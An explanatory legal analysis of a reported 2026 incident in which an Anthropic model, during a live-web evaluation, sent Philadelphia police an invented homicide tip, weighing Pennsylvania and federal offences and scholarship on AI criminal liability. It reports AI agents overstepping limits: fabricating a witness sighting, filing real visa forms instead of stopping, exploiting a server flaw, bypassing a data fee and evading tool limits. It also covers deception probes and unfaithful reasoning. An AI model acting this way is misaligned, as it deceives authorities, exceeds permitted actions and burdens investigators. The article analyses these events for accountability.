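# Who is legally responsible when an AI agent sends police a false report? The Philadelphia homicide tip of 2026

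## What happened in Philadelphia, and why did it raise a legal question?

On 18 July 2026, an AI model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real, unsolved homicide. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, was running an automated test on live websites, including the page where police ask the public for information about unsolved killings. Anthropic found the message in late September, told the police in early October and published an account on 9 October.

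Pennsylvania law makes it a crime to give police information that one knows to be false. The Philadelphia tip came from an AI agent, an AI model that takes actions, such as filling in web forms, without a person approving each step. Anthropic says nobody at the company chose the website or wrote the message. The law punishes people for this kind of act, but it is not obvious that any person committed this one.

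### The test and the tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts incidents into four categories. In three of them, Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a token or a fee to reach data, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-reading tool. The Philadelphia tip belongs to the remaining category, in which a model submitted "a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have".

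The model's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", which meant thinking of something a visitor might do on a page and then doing it. On 18 July it was given a page on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where a visitor might send in a tip.

According to the passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything or sending anything "destructive". The company conceded that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A police tip form needs no account or payment, and a visitor can leave the personal fields blank, so only the ban on "destructive" submissions might have applied. That depends on whether the word covers wasting a detective's time or just things like deleting data. The answer matters legally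 because Anthropic can point to a rule it had set if the tip broke an instruction, but otherwise the gap lies in instructions that people wrote.

The message opened with "I may have information regarding this case". It claimed that the writer recalled seeing "someone matching the description" around a street named on the page, at about the time of the killing, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report at length, notes that the page contained no description of a perpetrator. It also notes that the model left the name and contact fields empty, so the police had no way to reply.

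The tip was almost worthless as a lead. The street was already on the page, and "may have information" claims very little. The only definite claim was that the writer remembered a sighting, which could not be true because the writer was software that had never watched anyone on a street in Philadelphia.

### Eighty-one days

| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May | An Anthropic agent submits a visa application on the US State Department's website |
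| 18 July, 11:27 p.m. | Claude Haiku 4.5 submits the tip |
| August | Anthropic agents submit 19 more visa applications |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers the tip |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police, by the department's account |
| 8 October | Anthropic shares its finding with the police, by the company's account |
| 9 October | The police criticism and Anthropic's report are both public |

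Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. It was unaware of the tip for the first 72 days and knew about it for the last nine. The police statement called the whole "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, but the two periods raise different questions. The first is why nobody at Anthropic noticed that a test had sent a message to a police department. The second is whether people at the company should have told the police sooner once they knew a false homicide tip was in police records. Anthropic answers the second in a note at the end of its report, which Bot Mutiny quotes, saying it told the department "as soon as our technical review was complete".

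The same note dates that conversation to 8 October. The police give 7 October, as does CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), which describes Anthropic's report as still to come. Both dates may be right, since TechCrunch, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, reported that Anthropic notified the department on the Wednesday and met with it the next day. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) also mentions a meeting. Counting from 8 October makes the figures 82 and ten, which is not a material difference.

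Police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then searched the website's tip records, found the submission marked as spam and confirmed that it had gone no further, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. No homicide investigator had received it. Officials did not explain the spam flag or disclose which killing the tip concerned, ABC News reported. The department saw no sign of a breach of its systems, Bot Mutiny notes, citing the BBC. The agent had used a form open to any visitor.

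In its report, Anthropic described the incidents as having had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for the tip, based on what the police found. But the impact was minimal because the tip was flagged as spam on the police side, and none of Anthropic's own safeguards played a part. Without the flag, the same message could have reached a detective.

The visa applications came from related tests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports 20 applications, all for nonimmigrant visas, none of which the government had processed when they came to light. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, adds that they were incomplete and that the agents filed them after practice environments failed to load, which suggests that the agents were meant to use a mock-up. Anthropic did not name the organizations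 in its report, but the New York Times identified the State Department, in a passage reproduced in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026).

Fortune describes what looks like the same episode, in which a model submitted forms on a government website "instead of stopping before submission". If so, the visa agents overstepped a limit that the Philadelphia agent never had. It could also matter when the first application was sent and when Anthropic learned about it. If anyone there knew before 18 July that its agents could send real forms to government offices, the tip would be much easier to call foreseeable.

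### Sample text or deception?

According to Anthropic, the model "appears to have only been producing example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone in pursuit of a goal. It added that its view of these cases "may change with further analysis". The police objected that an AI system had presented an invented account "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide", but did not address what the model was trying to do. They reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported the criticism on the day it came out.

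Anthropic's statement and the police's statement are compatible. Anthropic was describing what the model was doing, and the police were describing how the message would look to whoever opened it, both of which would matter to a court.

Decent evidence supports Anthropic's reading. The task asked for examples, and the phrase about a matching description reads like stock language from other tips, pasted in where it made no sense. The contact fields were also blank, and one would expect a serious attempt to draw police into a conversation to fill them in. But the task was also to perform the examples, and the page was live. The model could have typed an obvious placeholder or a line saying that this was a test, but instead it wrote something that a busy officer might have taken for real.

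Anthropic's wording also leaves open whether the model knew the statement was false, which is a separate question from whether it aimed to mislead. A trainee who makes up a sighting while practising on a real police form may not want to deceive anyone, but still knows the sighting is made up. One of the main disputes in this case is whether anything comparable is true of an AI model, and whether a court would treat it as knowledge.

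Anthropic argued that most of the incidents in the report are forms of "persistence", where a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. The tip doesn't fit that pattern well, because in the published account nothing blocked the model from completing its task and no rule prohibited it from submitting the form.

Nearly all of the evidence on these points comes from Anthropic. The police have the submission itself and the time it arrived, but the company's own account is the source for the instructions, the course of the test and the date of discovery. In a statement that Bot Mutiny quotes from TechCrunch, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the voluntary disclosure but said it showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification". Stosz is a former head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Verification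 would matter even more in court, because each side could demand the test's records and question the people who ran it.

Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches this sort of behaviour. It also built tools that, in Anthropic's own tests, blocked every case it had described. It briefed the White House and notified the agencies involved.

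### Who could answer for it, and in what kind of case

Responsibility could fall on the model, the Anthropic staff who designed or supervised the test, or Anthropic as a company. Many incidents with AI agents also involve a customer who set the agent to work. Here Anthropic built the model, wrote the instructions and ran the test, so there is no outside user to share the blame.

In law, "responsible" can mean criminally liable or civilly liable. Criminal liability is guilt of an offence. The state brings the case, in Philadelphia normally through the District Attorney's office, and a conviction can lead to a fine, probation or prison. Civil liability is an obligation to a person or organisation that has been wronged. The wronged party sues, usually for money and sometimes also for a court order requiring the defendant to do something or stop doing it. One event can lead to both kinds of case,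 as when a drunk driver goes to prison for a crash and also has to pay the person injured.

A person can commit a crime without harming anyone, but a civil claim for negligence (failing to take reasonable care) succeeds only if the carelessness caused harm that the law recognises. The spam flag therefore tends to help a defendant more in a lawsuit than in a prosecution.

For most crimes, the prosecution must prove two elements. The conduct element (*actus reus*) is the act that the offence forbids, and the mental element (*mens rea*) is the state of mind that it requires. Someone who mistakenly but in good faith tells police that a neighbour's car was at the scene has given them false information, but has not committed the crime of lying to them.

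Different offences require different states of mind. Acting knowingly means being aware that a fact is true. Acting recklessly, a lower standard, means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Pennsylvania's false-report offence requires knowledge. A person must generally have the required state of mind when they act, so finding out afterwards is not enough.

A person who knowingly sends a false tip supplies both the act and the knowledge that these rules require, but in the Philadelphia case it is hard to find both in one defendant. The model sent the tip, but it is unclear whether a model can have a state of mind that the law recognises, or be a defendant at all. Anthropic's staff have minds and can be defendants, but the company says they did not learn of the tip until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Courts are used to companies as defendants, but a company has no mind of its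 own, so a prosecutor would normally have to show that somebody who worked there had the knowledge.

The standard of proof, which is how sure a court must be, also differs between criminal and civil cases. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. An ordinary civil claim needs only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning it is more likely true than not. Suppose a court had already accepted that an AI model can know things, and jurors thought it 70 per cent likely that this model knew the sighting was false. They should decide that point for the person suing in a civil case but acquit in a criminal one, because a 30 per cent chance of the innocent explanation is surely a reasonable doubt. The uncertainty in Anthropic's word "appears" could therefore be enough to defeat a prosecution but not to win the same point in a civil case.

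A negligence claim would avoid much of this, since it does not require anyone to have known that the tip was false. The court would ask whether Anthropic took reasonable care, and the obvious evidence would be the loose instructions and the 72 days without detection. It would still be hard to show what harm an unread message did.

On 12 October, ABC News reported no charge or lawsuit over the tip. The only lawsuit it mentioned was against another developer, OpenAI, whose agents had allegedly accessed the systems of the start-up Hugging Face without authorization. In the statement ABC quoted, the police pressed Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards and did not mention prosecution. EconoTimes's coverage on 5 December focused mainly on changes to Anthropic's test procedures. A case could still be brought later, because the time limits for doing so run to years.

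## Which crime would a person commit by sending this tip?

If a person who had never been near the street had typed the same words into the same form on the night of 18 July, the best-fitting charge in Pennsylvania would be pretending to give police information about a crime while knowing they had none. This is a minor offence with a maximum sentence of one year in prison. Prosecutors could consider several heavier charges, but most require an intention or a consequence that would be hard to prove from this message.

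The sender's purpose matters for some of these charges. A hoaxer wants detectives to believe the story, while someone testing web forms for an employer might type something plausible as sample text without caring whether anybody reads it. The tester is closer to what Anthropic described, a model producing example content.

### Three kinds of false report

Section 4906 of Pennsylvania's criminal code, which makes false reports an offence, covers three kinds of conduct (Pennsylvania General Assembly, *Perjury and Falsification in Official Matters*).

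Subsection (a) applies to a person who "knowingly gives false information to any law enforcement officer" and does so "with intent to implicate another". The tip probably falls outside it. The message mentioned "someone matching the description" but gave no name, and the web page contained no description, so the sender could hardly have meant to implicate anyone. A prosecutor could answer that police might have their own description, in which case the tip would place a person like their suspect near the scene, but the subsection depends on what the sender intended. It might apply to a hoaxer who had a particular neighbour in mind and expected police to make the connection.

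Subsection (b)(1) makes it an offence to report to police "an offense or other incident within their concern" while knowing "that it did not occur". Reporting a made-up burglary would be an example. This homicide was real, so a prosecutor would have to treat the sighting as the "incident". That reading is possible, since a stranger near the scene would concern detectives. However, it would leave very little for the remaining clause to cover, and courts generally avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant.

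That remaining clause, subsection (b)(2), applies when someone "pretends to furnish such authorities with information relating to an offense or incident" and knows that they have none. This nearly describes the tip. The homicide is the offence, the form goes to the police, and the invented sighting is the pretended information. A defence lawyer might argue that the sender did have some information, because the page gave the street and the approximate time, but that argument is weak because police had published those details themselves.

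Pennsylvania took the wording almost unchanged from section 241.5 of the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, completed in 1962 for states to adapt. The state enacted its version in December 1972. The Model Penal Code treats falsely incriminating someone as a misdemeanor (a crime less serious than a felony) and the two kinds of fictitious report as petty misdemeanors. Pennsylvania kept that ranking but used its own grades. False incrimination is a misdemeanor of the second degree, and fictitious reports are misdemeanors of the third degree, the lowest grade. The ranking makes sense because a lie about a particular person can get that person jailed, while an invented sighting that identifies no one mostly wastes detectives' time.

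### Does "I may have information" get the sender off?

The hedge in "I may have information regarding this case" probably wouldn't help the sender, because subsection (b)(2) is about pretending to have something to offer, and that sentence is a fairly typical way of doing so. The hedge would help if the offence consisted of stating a definite falsehood.

The hedge isn't literally true either. Honest witnesses write "may" because they are unsure whether what they saw is relevant, but a sender who saw nothing has no such doubt. If the message had ended after that first sentence, a jury might have wondered whether the sender had heard a rumour and was being cautious. But in the next sentence the sender claims to "recall seeing" someone, which makes that hard to believe.

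A more technical version of the argument relies on section 4901, which defines "statement" for the chapter. The definition covers any representation, but it includes a claim about a belief or other state of mind only if the claim clearly relates to that state of mind, separately from or in addition to the underlying facts. A lawyer could say that "I recall" describes only the sender's memory, but anyone who claims to recall seeing a person is also claiming to have seen one, which is a statement of fact. The definition also matters less for subsection (b)(2) than for unsworn falsification, because only the unsworn falsification provision uses the word "statement".

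### What the sender has to know

Section 302 of the criminal code defines knowledge as awareness, so the sender must be aware that they have no information about the killing. People normally know whether they remember seeing someone, so both the hoaxer and the tester would easily meet this element.

Pennsylvania's Superior Court, which hears most criminal appeals in the state, has treated knowledge as a question of fact. In *Commonwealth v. Norman* (2004), Judge Stevens upheld a Philadelphia police officer's conviction under subsection (b). In October 2001, her partner had sent a message from their patrol car's computer claiming that they had anthrax in the car. When supervisors questioned the two officers, Norman denied knowing anything about it and suggested that somebody had got into the unlocked car. She later admitted seeing the message on the screen before it was sent. The court found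 this evidence "more than sufficient" because she had known the truth when she lied.

Stevens relied on Judge Johnson's earlier decision in *Com. v. Hlatky* (1993), a case that began with an ambulance call for an injured child. That defendant also knew what had happened when he gave police false answers. Norman's admission established what she knew. To prove what an anonymous tipster knew, a prosecutor would need other evidence, such as phone records showing that the sender was in another city that night.

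Both defendants had been answering police questions, and the law on lying in that situation is less clear. In *Commonwealth v. Shelly* (1997), the Superior Court held that no statute made "mere lying" in response to police questioning a crime, which is hard to reconcile with the other two decisions. The tip doesn't raise this problem, because nobody had questioned the sender, and a person who fills in a tip form is volunteering the story.

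The tester is a harder case. Subsection (b)(2) does not expressly require an intent to mislead, although several neighbouring offences do, and a prosecutor would argue that the legislature left it out on purpose. On that reading, a tester who saw nothing and sent police a message claiming otherwise is guilty. The defence would rely on the word "pretends". A person normally pretends to somebody, and a tester who thought the page was a mock-up was not pretending anything to the police.

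Where a statute specifies no mental element for part of an offence, the code's general rule in section 302 requires at least recklessness. A tester who honestly believed the form was a dummy should therefore escape conviction.

### Unsworn falsification

Section 4904 covers lies to officials outside sworn testimony. Its main provision applies to a person who "makes any written false statement which he does not believe to be true", with intent to mislead a public servant performing an official function. This offense is a misdemeanor of the second degree, so it carries a higher maximum penalty than the best-fitting false-report charge, even though both could apply to the same lie.

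The hoaxer fits this description quite well, because the message is in writing, the sender doesn't believe it, and a detective who reads tips is a public servant doing official work. Intent is harder to prove, because a jury could read the blank contact fields as carelessness, a joke or a sign that the sender never expected a reply. The tester has a good defence, because someone who doesn't care whether anyone reads the message isn't trying to mislead the reader.

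In other cases, judges have disagreed about what counts as "written". In *Commonwealth v. Williams* (2023), Judge McLaughlin wrote for a five-to-four majority of the Superior Court that a detective had made no written statement when a colleague typed up his interview answers and he signed each page. The dissenters thought that signing was enough. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania agreed to review the point in *Commonwealth v. Williams* (2024), and Justice Dougherty delivered its opinion in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Nathaniel Williams* (2025), so the 2023 ruling is not the final decision. The dispute shouldn't affect a tip form, because the sender types the words personally.

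Section 4904 also has a lesser version, a misdemeanor of the third degree, that requires no intent to mislead. It applies to false statements on a form "bearing notice, authorized by law" that such statements are punishable. Tax and licensing forms often carry such a notice. This version does not apply without one, so a prosecutor would need to show that the tip form carried a notice on 18 July. That seems unlikely, because a threat of prosecution could deter the nervous witnesses the form was meant to reassure, but only the form itself could confirm it. When police launched the murder site, PhillyVoice (2019) reported that people could complete a form at the bottom of each case page by name or anonymously, and quoted a deputy commissioner who called the site a "safe pathway" for information. The City of Philadelphia's *Submit a tip to the police* also invites anonymous tips, though it concerns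 a different form.

A sender who confessed might also have a defence under section 4904 that section 4906 doesn't offer. Section 4904 adopts several rules from the law of perjury, including one on retraction. A person is not guilty if they take back the falsehood during the same proceeding, before it is clear that it will be exposed and before it has substantially affected the proceeding. The Philadelphia tip met both conditions until October. A hoaxer who confessed before then would have a decent argument, although the rule was designed for testimony and a court would have to accept that a homicide investigation is a "proceeding". On a false-report charge under section 4906, the same confession could only persuade a prosecutor to drop the case or a judge to be lenient.

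### Obstruction and false records

Section 5101 of the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Obstructing Governmental Operations* makes it a second-degree misdemeanor to intentionally obstruct, impair or pervert the administration of law by force, physical interference, a breach of official duty or "any other unlawful act".

Lying alone may not be enough for obstruction. McLaughlin followed *Shelly* in holding that an "unlawful act" must break some codified law, and that lying in an interview did not. A false tip could qualify even on that narrow view, because section 4906 makes it a crime in its own right. The bigger problem is that the tip obstructed nothing. If a hoaxer wanted to derail the investigation, a prosecutor could try a charge of attempted obstruction, but would have to prove that intent, and this message is a weak way to derail an investigation.

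Section 4911, on tampering with public records, may be a more serious threat. It forbids knowingly making "a false entry in" a record or document that the government receives or keeps for information, and this part of the section does not require intent to mislead. A tester who knew the form was live could therefore be at risk of a second-degree misdemeanor. The section also covers police files. In *Williams*, the Superior Court accepted that a homicide file was such a record, although it did not find enough evidence of a false entry.

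One decent reply is that an unsolicited message is arguably a new document and not an "entry" in anything. Another comes from a 1984 case in which the state Supreme Court found that a police chief had not broken this law by destroying old logbooks. The logbooks resembled diaries, and nothing showed that he had a duty to keep them. A message in a spam folder looks more like those logbooks than like a homicide file. A defence lawyer could also argue that the legislature wrote a specific law for false reports and meant prosecutors to use it. But Pennsylvania lets prosecutors charge under every criminal statute that fits, however general, so this argument would carry less weight than it might elsewhere.

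Section 4910, on fabricating evidence, might also apply to the hoaxer. It covers a person who believes an investigation is under way and presents a document they know to be false, intending to mislead an official working on the investigation. But the section's title refers to "physical evidence", and a court might hesitate to apply it to a few typed sentences. Section 4905, on false alarms, doesn't apply, because it concerns fires and other emergencies.

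### Penalties and time limits

The code's general sentencing provisions set the maximum for each grade. The table gives the figures for an individual defendant.

| Offence | Grade | Maximum prison term | Maximum fine | Fit with the tip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| § 4906(a), falsely incriminating another | Second-degree misdemeanor | 2 years | $5,000 | Poor: it points at nobody |
| § 4906(b)(1), reporting an incident that did not occur | Third-degree misdemeanor | 1 year | $2,500 | Doubtful: the homicide was real |
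| § 4906(b)(2), pretending to have information | Third-degree misdemeanor | 1 year | $2,500 | Good |
| § 4904(a), unsworn falsification | Second-degree misdemeanor | 2 years | $5,000 | Fair for a hoaxer, poor for a tester |
| § 4904(b), false statement on a form with a warning | Third-degree misdemeanor | 1 year | $2,500 | Only if the form had a warning |
| § 5101, obstruction | Second-degree misdemeanor | 2 years | $5,000 | Poor: it obstructed nothing |
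| § 4911(a)(1), false entry in a public record | Second-degree misdemeanor | 2 years | $5,000 | Arguable |

Anyone convicted under section 4904 must also pay a fine of at least $1,000. A false-report charge goes up one grade if the report diverts police from a declared state of emergency or concerns a stolen or lost firearm, but neither applies here.

A first offender would probably get far less than the maximum sentence. Norman, a serving police officer who lied to her own department about an anthrax message, received six months of probation and did not have to report to a probation officer.

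Most Pennsylvania misdemeanors have a two-year time limit, but every offence in the table has a five-year limit. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Other offenses* lists the false-statement sections and obstruction among the crimes with the longer period. That period starts the day after the offence, so a prosecutor would have until 18 July 2031. The deadline might be later for someone living outside Pennsylvania, because a defendant's absence from the state is one of the circumstances that pause the time limit, according to FindLaw's *Pennsylvania Criminal Statute of Limitations Laws*.

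### A message in the spam folder, sent from another state

The spam flag would probably not protect the sender from a charge under subsection (b)(2). An offence is generally complete once every element has occurred, and the elements here are the pretence and the sender's knowledge. The clause does not require an officer to read the report, believe it or act on it. The rule on states of emergency supports this reading, because it raises the grade of the offence when the report diverts police resources. That would make little sense if the basic offence already required some diversion.

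A defendant could still argue that a message in a spam folder never reached the police. Officers heard the lies in person in *Norman* and *Hlatky*, so neither decision settles the point. But the department's website received and stored the tip, just as a police station has received a letter even if a clerk puts it in a junk tray unread. If a court disagreed, the sender could still be charged with attempt, which Pennsylvania generally grades at the same level as the completed crime.

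The flag matters more under subsection (a), which requires the sender to give the information to an "officer". Subsection (b) refers to "authorities", a word that more easily covers a department's computer system.

Sending the tip from another state is not much of a defence. Under section 102 of the criminal code, Pennsylvania can convict a person if either the conduct or the result that forms part of the offence occurs within the state. Someone who types the tip in San Francisco still furnishes information to the Philadelphia police at least partly in Pennsylvania, where they receive it. The section also covers conduct elsewhere that amounts to an attempt to commit a crime in Pennsylvania, so the sender would gain little by arguing that everything happened in California. In practice, a prosecutor might well decide that a third-degree misdemeanor isn't worth the trouble of bringing someone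 across the country.

### Why federal law treats visa forms differently

The main federal law on lying to the government, section 1001 of Title 18 of the United States Code, is much harsher. It makes a false statement a felony, normally punishable by up to five years in prison, and an individual can be fined up to $250,000. The speaker needn't be under oath. But the statement must concern a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, and a tip to city police about a local killing ordinarily doesn't. Courts have applied the section to some lies told to state and local agencies that were running federally funded programmes, so a prosecutor might look for a federal role in the investigation, though nothing in the police account suggests there was one.

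A person who typed the same invented sighting into the FBI's online tip form could face the federal charge. So could someone who filed false visa applications with the State Department. Anthropic's agents may have done this, if the details they entered were untrue.

The federal offence is harder to prove in other respects. The falsehood must be material, meaning capable of influencing an official decision, which Pennsylvania's false-report offence does not require. A vague sighting on a street that police already knew about might not be material. The speaker must also act "knowingly and willfully", and since 2014 the Justice Department has accepted that this means knowing that the conduct is unlawful. A tester who had never considered whether sample text could break the law would therefore have a defence to the federal charge, but that defence is not available under Pennsylvania's subsection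 (b)(2).

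## Can the AI model itself be guilty?

Pennsylvania could not convict Claude Haiku 4.5 of a crime today because the state's criminal law applies only to persons, which include humans and organisations but not software. Even if the legislature changed that, a prosecutor would have to prove that the model knew it had no information about the killing, and the published evidence doesn't settle whether it did. Legal scholars disagree about whether the law should change, and their proposals would lead to quite different results for the tip.

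### Why software can't be a defendant

The false-report offence applies to "a person", and so do the definitions of knowledge and recklessness in section 302, but the criminal code never defines "person". Section 103 of the Pennsylvania legislature's *Title 18 Crimes and Offenses* uses the word only in defining other terms, such as "whoever", which includes "any person". The Model Penal Code defines "person" to include natural persons and, where relevant, corporations and unincorporated associations, but Pennsylvania left that definition out. A court would instead use the general definitions for the state's statutes in section 1991 of Title 1, where "person" includes corporations, partnerships, trusts, most government bodies and natural persons.

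Everything on the list is either a human being or an arrangement that humans set up and run under the law. A language model is neither, although a prosecutor could point out that "includes" leaves the list open. Judges have little room to extend it, because section 107 abolishes crimes that no statute creates and section 104 makes fair warning one of the code's purposes. The legislature also wrote a separate section, 307, on when a corporation is guilty of an offence, so software would presumably need its own section too.

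The conduct element is a smaller obstacle. The code defines an "act" as "a bodily movement whether voluntary or involuntary", and a program filling in a web form makes no such movement. A court might set this definition aside, since the code's definitions don't apply where the context clearly requires otherwise, and corporations can commit crimes without having bodies. But a corporation acts through its employees, and no Anthropic employee typed this message.

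Federal judges faced a similar question in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), where a computer scientist had named an AI system as the inventor on two patent applications. The appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor because the Patent Act requires an "individual". It didn't consider how inventive the system was. "Person" is broader than "individual", so the decision doesn't settle the Pennsylvania question, but a judge there would probably also start from the statute's text. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 went further by passing laws against granting AI legal personhood.

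### What "knowing" could mean for a language model

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text from patterns in its training and the text so far. Section 302 equates knowledge with awareness, so whether a model can know something in the legal sense depends on what awareness requires.

If knowledge requires conscious experience, a prosecution would fail, because nobody can prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a language model has any. But courts usually infer what people knew from what they had seen, said and done, without examining their experience. A court could take the same approach to a model and say that the model knows a fact if it contains the information and uses that information to guide its behaviour.

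On that functional test, the invented sighting is the best evidence against the model. Claude models normally identify themselves as AI when a user asks, so Haiku 4.5 almost certainly had the information that it was software and had never stood on a street in Philadelphia. The claim to match a description is weaker evidence. The model had processed the page, since it copied the street name from it, but detecting that a description is missing is harder than copying a street name.

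*Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, distinguishes several ways a chatbot can produce a falsehood. The chatbot may make something up, repeat an error from its training in good faith, or play a character who deceives. A good-faith error seems impossible here, since no training text could have taught the model that it had seen a stranger near this killing.

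The remaining possibilities are that the model invented the sighting or was playing a role. *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024), by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argues that language models produce bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning talk that is indifferent to truth. If this is right, the model was not aware that the sighting was false, because it wasn't keeping track of truth at all. In a human, such indifference might look like recklessness, but section 302 requires a reckless person to disregard a risk "consciously", so the question of the model's awareness remains.

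Anthropic's view is that the model was producing example content, which is closer to role play. That would count against an intent to deceive, but it would help the prosecution show that the model knew the report was false, because anyone who composes a sample tip knows that the sighting is invented. The writer may not know, however, that the sample will reach the police.

For a human defendant, section 304 makes a reasonable mistake of fact a defence if the mistake rules out the required knowledge. The argument would then depend on whether the model treated the form as live. Its instructions are some evidence that it did, or at least that it had reason to, because a ban on buying things and opening accounts makes little sense on a mock-up.

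Another incident in the same disclosure shows what stronger evidence of purpose might look like. Bot Mutiny describes how Claude Mythos 5 found a token in a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query data that the agency charges for, "without paying the fee". An observer can infer an aim from those steps. The Philadelphia model sent one message through one open form, which is much weaker evidence of an aim.

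### What the transcript could show

The transcript of the test run should contain the model's instructions, the page as the model received it, any reasoning it wrote and the final submission, so it could show whether the instructions described the websites as live. If the model had written that the form belonged to real police and that it would send an invented sighting anyway, a prosecutor would have good evidence of awareness. If it had written that the page was an exercise, that would support the defence of mistake.

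The absence of such notes would prove little, because Haiku 4.5 can run without a written reasoning step, and written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what produced an answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by slipping hints into exam questions. When a model used the hint, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and in that of DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent of the time.

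Only part of the record is public. Bot Mutiny reproduces the message with the street name removed, a phrase from the task and a summary of the instructions, but none of the model's reasoning. Anthropic said it had withheld some details of each case to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems and because the organisations had asked not to be named. These are fairly weak reasons for withholding the Philadelphia transcript, since the police have named the website themselves and the model exploited no flaw in it. The police may have other reasons for wanting discretion in an unsolved homicide.

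Two weeks later, Anthropic published much more about a different incident. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers hacking tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran on Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic examined the main transcript in detail, discussed the other eight, and published its assessment alongside an independent report. Publishing a similar assessment and independent report on the Philadelphia run would be more useful than arguing further about the wording of a four-line tip.

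Investigators could also show the same model the same page a thousand times, which is impossible with a human suspect. If it nearly always typed an obvious placeholder, the July message would look like a fluke. If it regularly invented sightings but stopped whenever it was told that real officers would read them, that would suggest it could tell a live form from an exercise. The experiment would reveal the model's tendencies, but a criminal court has to decide what was true on one particular night.

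Another possibility is to look inside the model. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety lab, trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity. When set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive ones in their tests. They still judged the method too weak to be a robust defence against deception. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had earlier shown in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that classifiers trained to separate true sentences from false ones could fail when the researchers added a "not". The tip would be an especially hard case, because a model may internally represent what it writes as false both when it is lying and when it is writing a sample.

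### Hallevy's case for convicting an AI

Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli criminal law scholar, set out three models of liability in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010). In the first, a person who uses an AI to commit a crime is guilty of it, and the AI is an innocent agent, meaning that it carries out the crime without being guilty itself. In the second, programmers or users are guilty of an offence they did not plan but should have foreseen as a natural and probable consequence of their conduct. In the third, direct liability, the AI itself is the offender.

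Under the innocent-agent model, nobody can be convicted for the tip unless someone at Anthropic knew that the AI model would send police false information. Section 306 of Pennsylvania's code also refers to causing "an innocent or irresponsible person" to act, and an AI model isn't a person. That may not matter much, since someone who deliberately uses software to lie to the police commits the offence directly. The foreseeability model fits the loose instructions better, but Hallevy would allow developers who were merely careless to be convicted only of offences for which negligence is enough, and the false-report offence requires knowledge.

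Direct liability is the one approach that could make Haiku 4.5 guilty. Hallevy argues that the mental element is easier to satisfy than people tend to assume. On his account, knowledge means taking in factual data and understanding it, which a machine can do, and feelings such as hatred matter to very few crimes. A court applying this test could find that the model took in the page, had no sighting to report and claimed one anyway. But if the model was only completing a familiar pattern, it may not have understood the data, and a court might acquit it even under Hallevy's test.

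Hallevy defends the idea by comparing AI models with corporations, which courts convict although they have no feelings or bodies. Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Thomas Weigend reply in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (2016) that criminal punishment expresses blame, and that blame makes sense only for an agent that can look back on its conduct and judge it by moral standards. The comparison also has a practical weakness, because a fine gives a company's managers a reason to change how it behaves, but a language model has no managers of its own and no money.

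Hallevy suggests equivalents for the usual penalties, such as deleting an AI system in place of execution or switching it off for a time in place of prison. The best-fitting false-report charge carries a sentence of up to a year. Switching off Haiku 4.5 for a year would mostly punish Anthropic's customers, who were using the same model for unrelated work. The run that produced the tip had ended long before anyone discovered it. Developers can also reform a model without a conviction. Fortune reported that after the incident Anthropic was already changing its training to "reduce the likelihood of further misbehavior".

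### Would punishing the model do any good?

Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch of the University of Surrey address that question in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Abbott later represented the computer scientist in *Thaler v. Vidal*, so he is not opposed to giving AI a place in the law. They focus mainly on what they call "hard AI crime", where an AI does something that would be a crime if a person did it and prosecutors cannot trace it to any human's criminal conduct.

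Abbott and Sarch see two main benefits in punishing an AI. Developers and owners who stood to lose a valuable system would take more care, and official condemnation would show victims that the wrong done to them mattered. One objection is that a machine without a mind cannot deserve punishment. Abbott and Sarch answer that the law already convicts corporations, and that it could define an AI's intentions by how the system functions. A system that plans for an outcome and adjusts its behaviour to bring it about might count as intending it.

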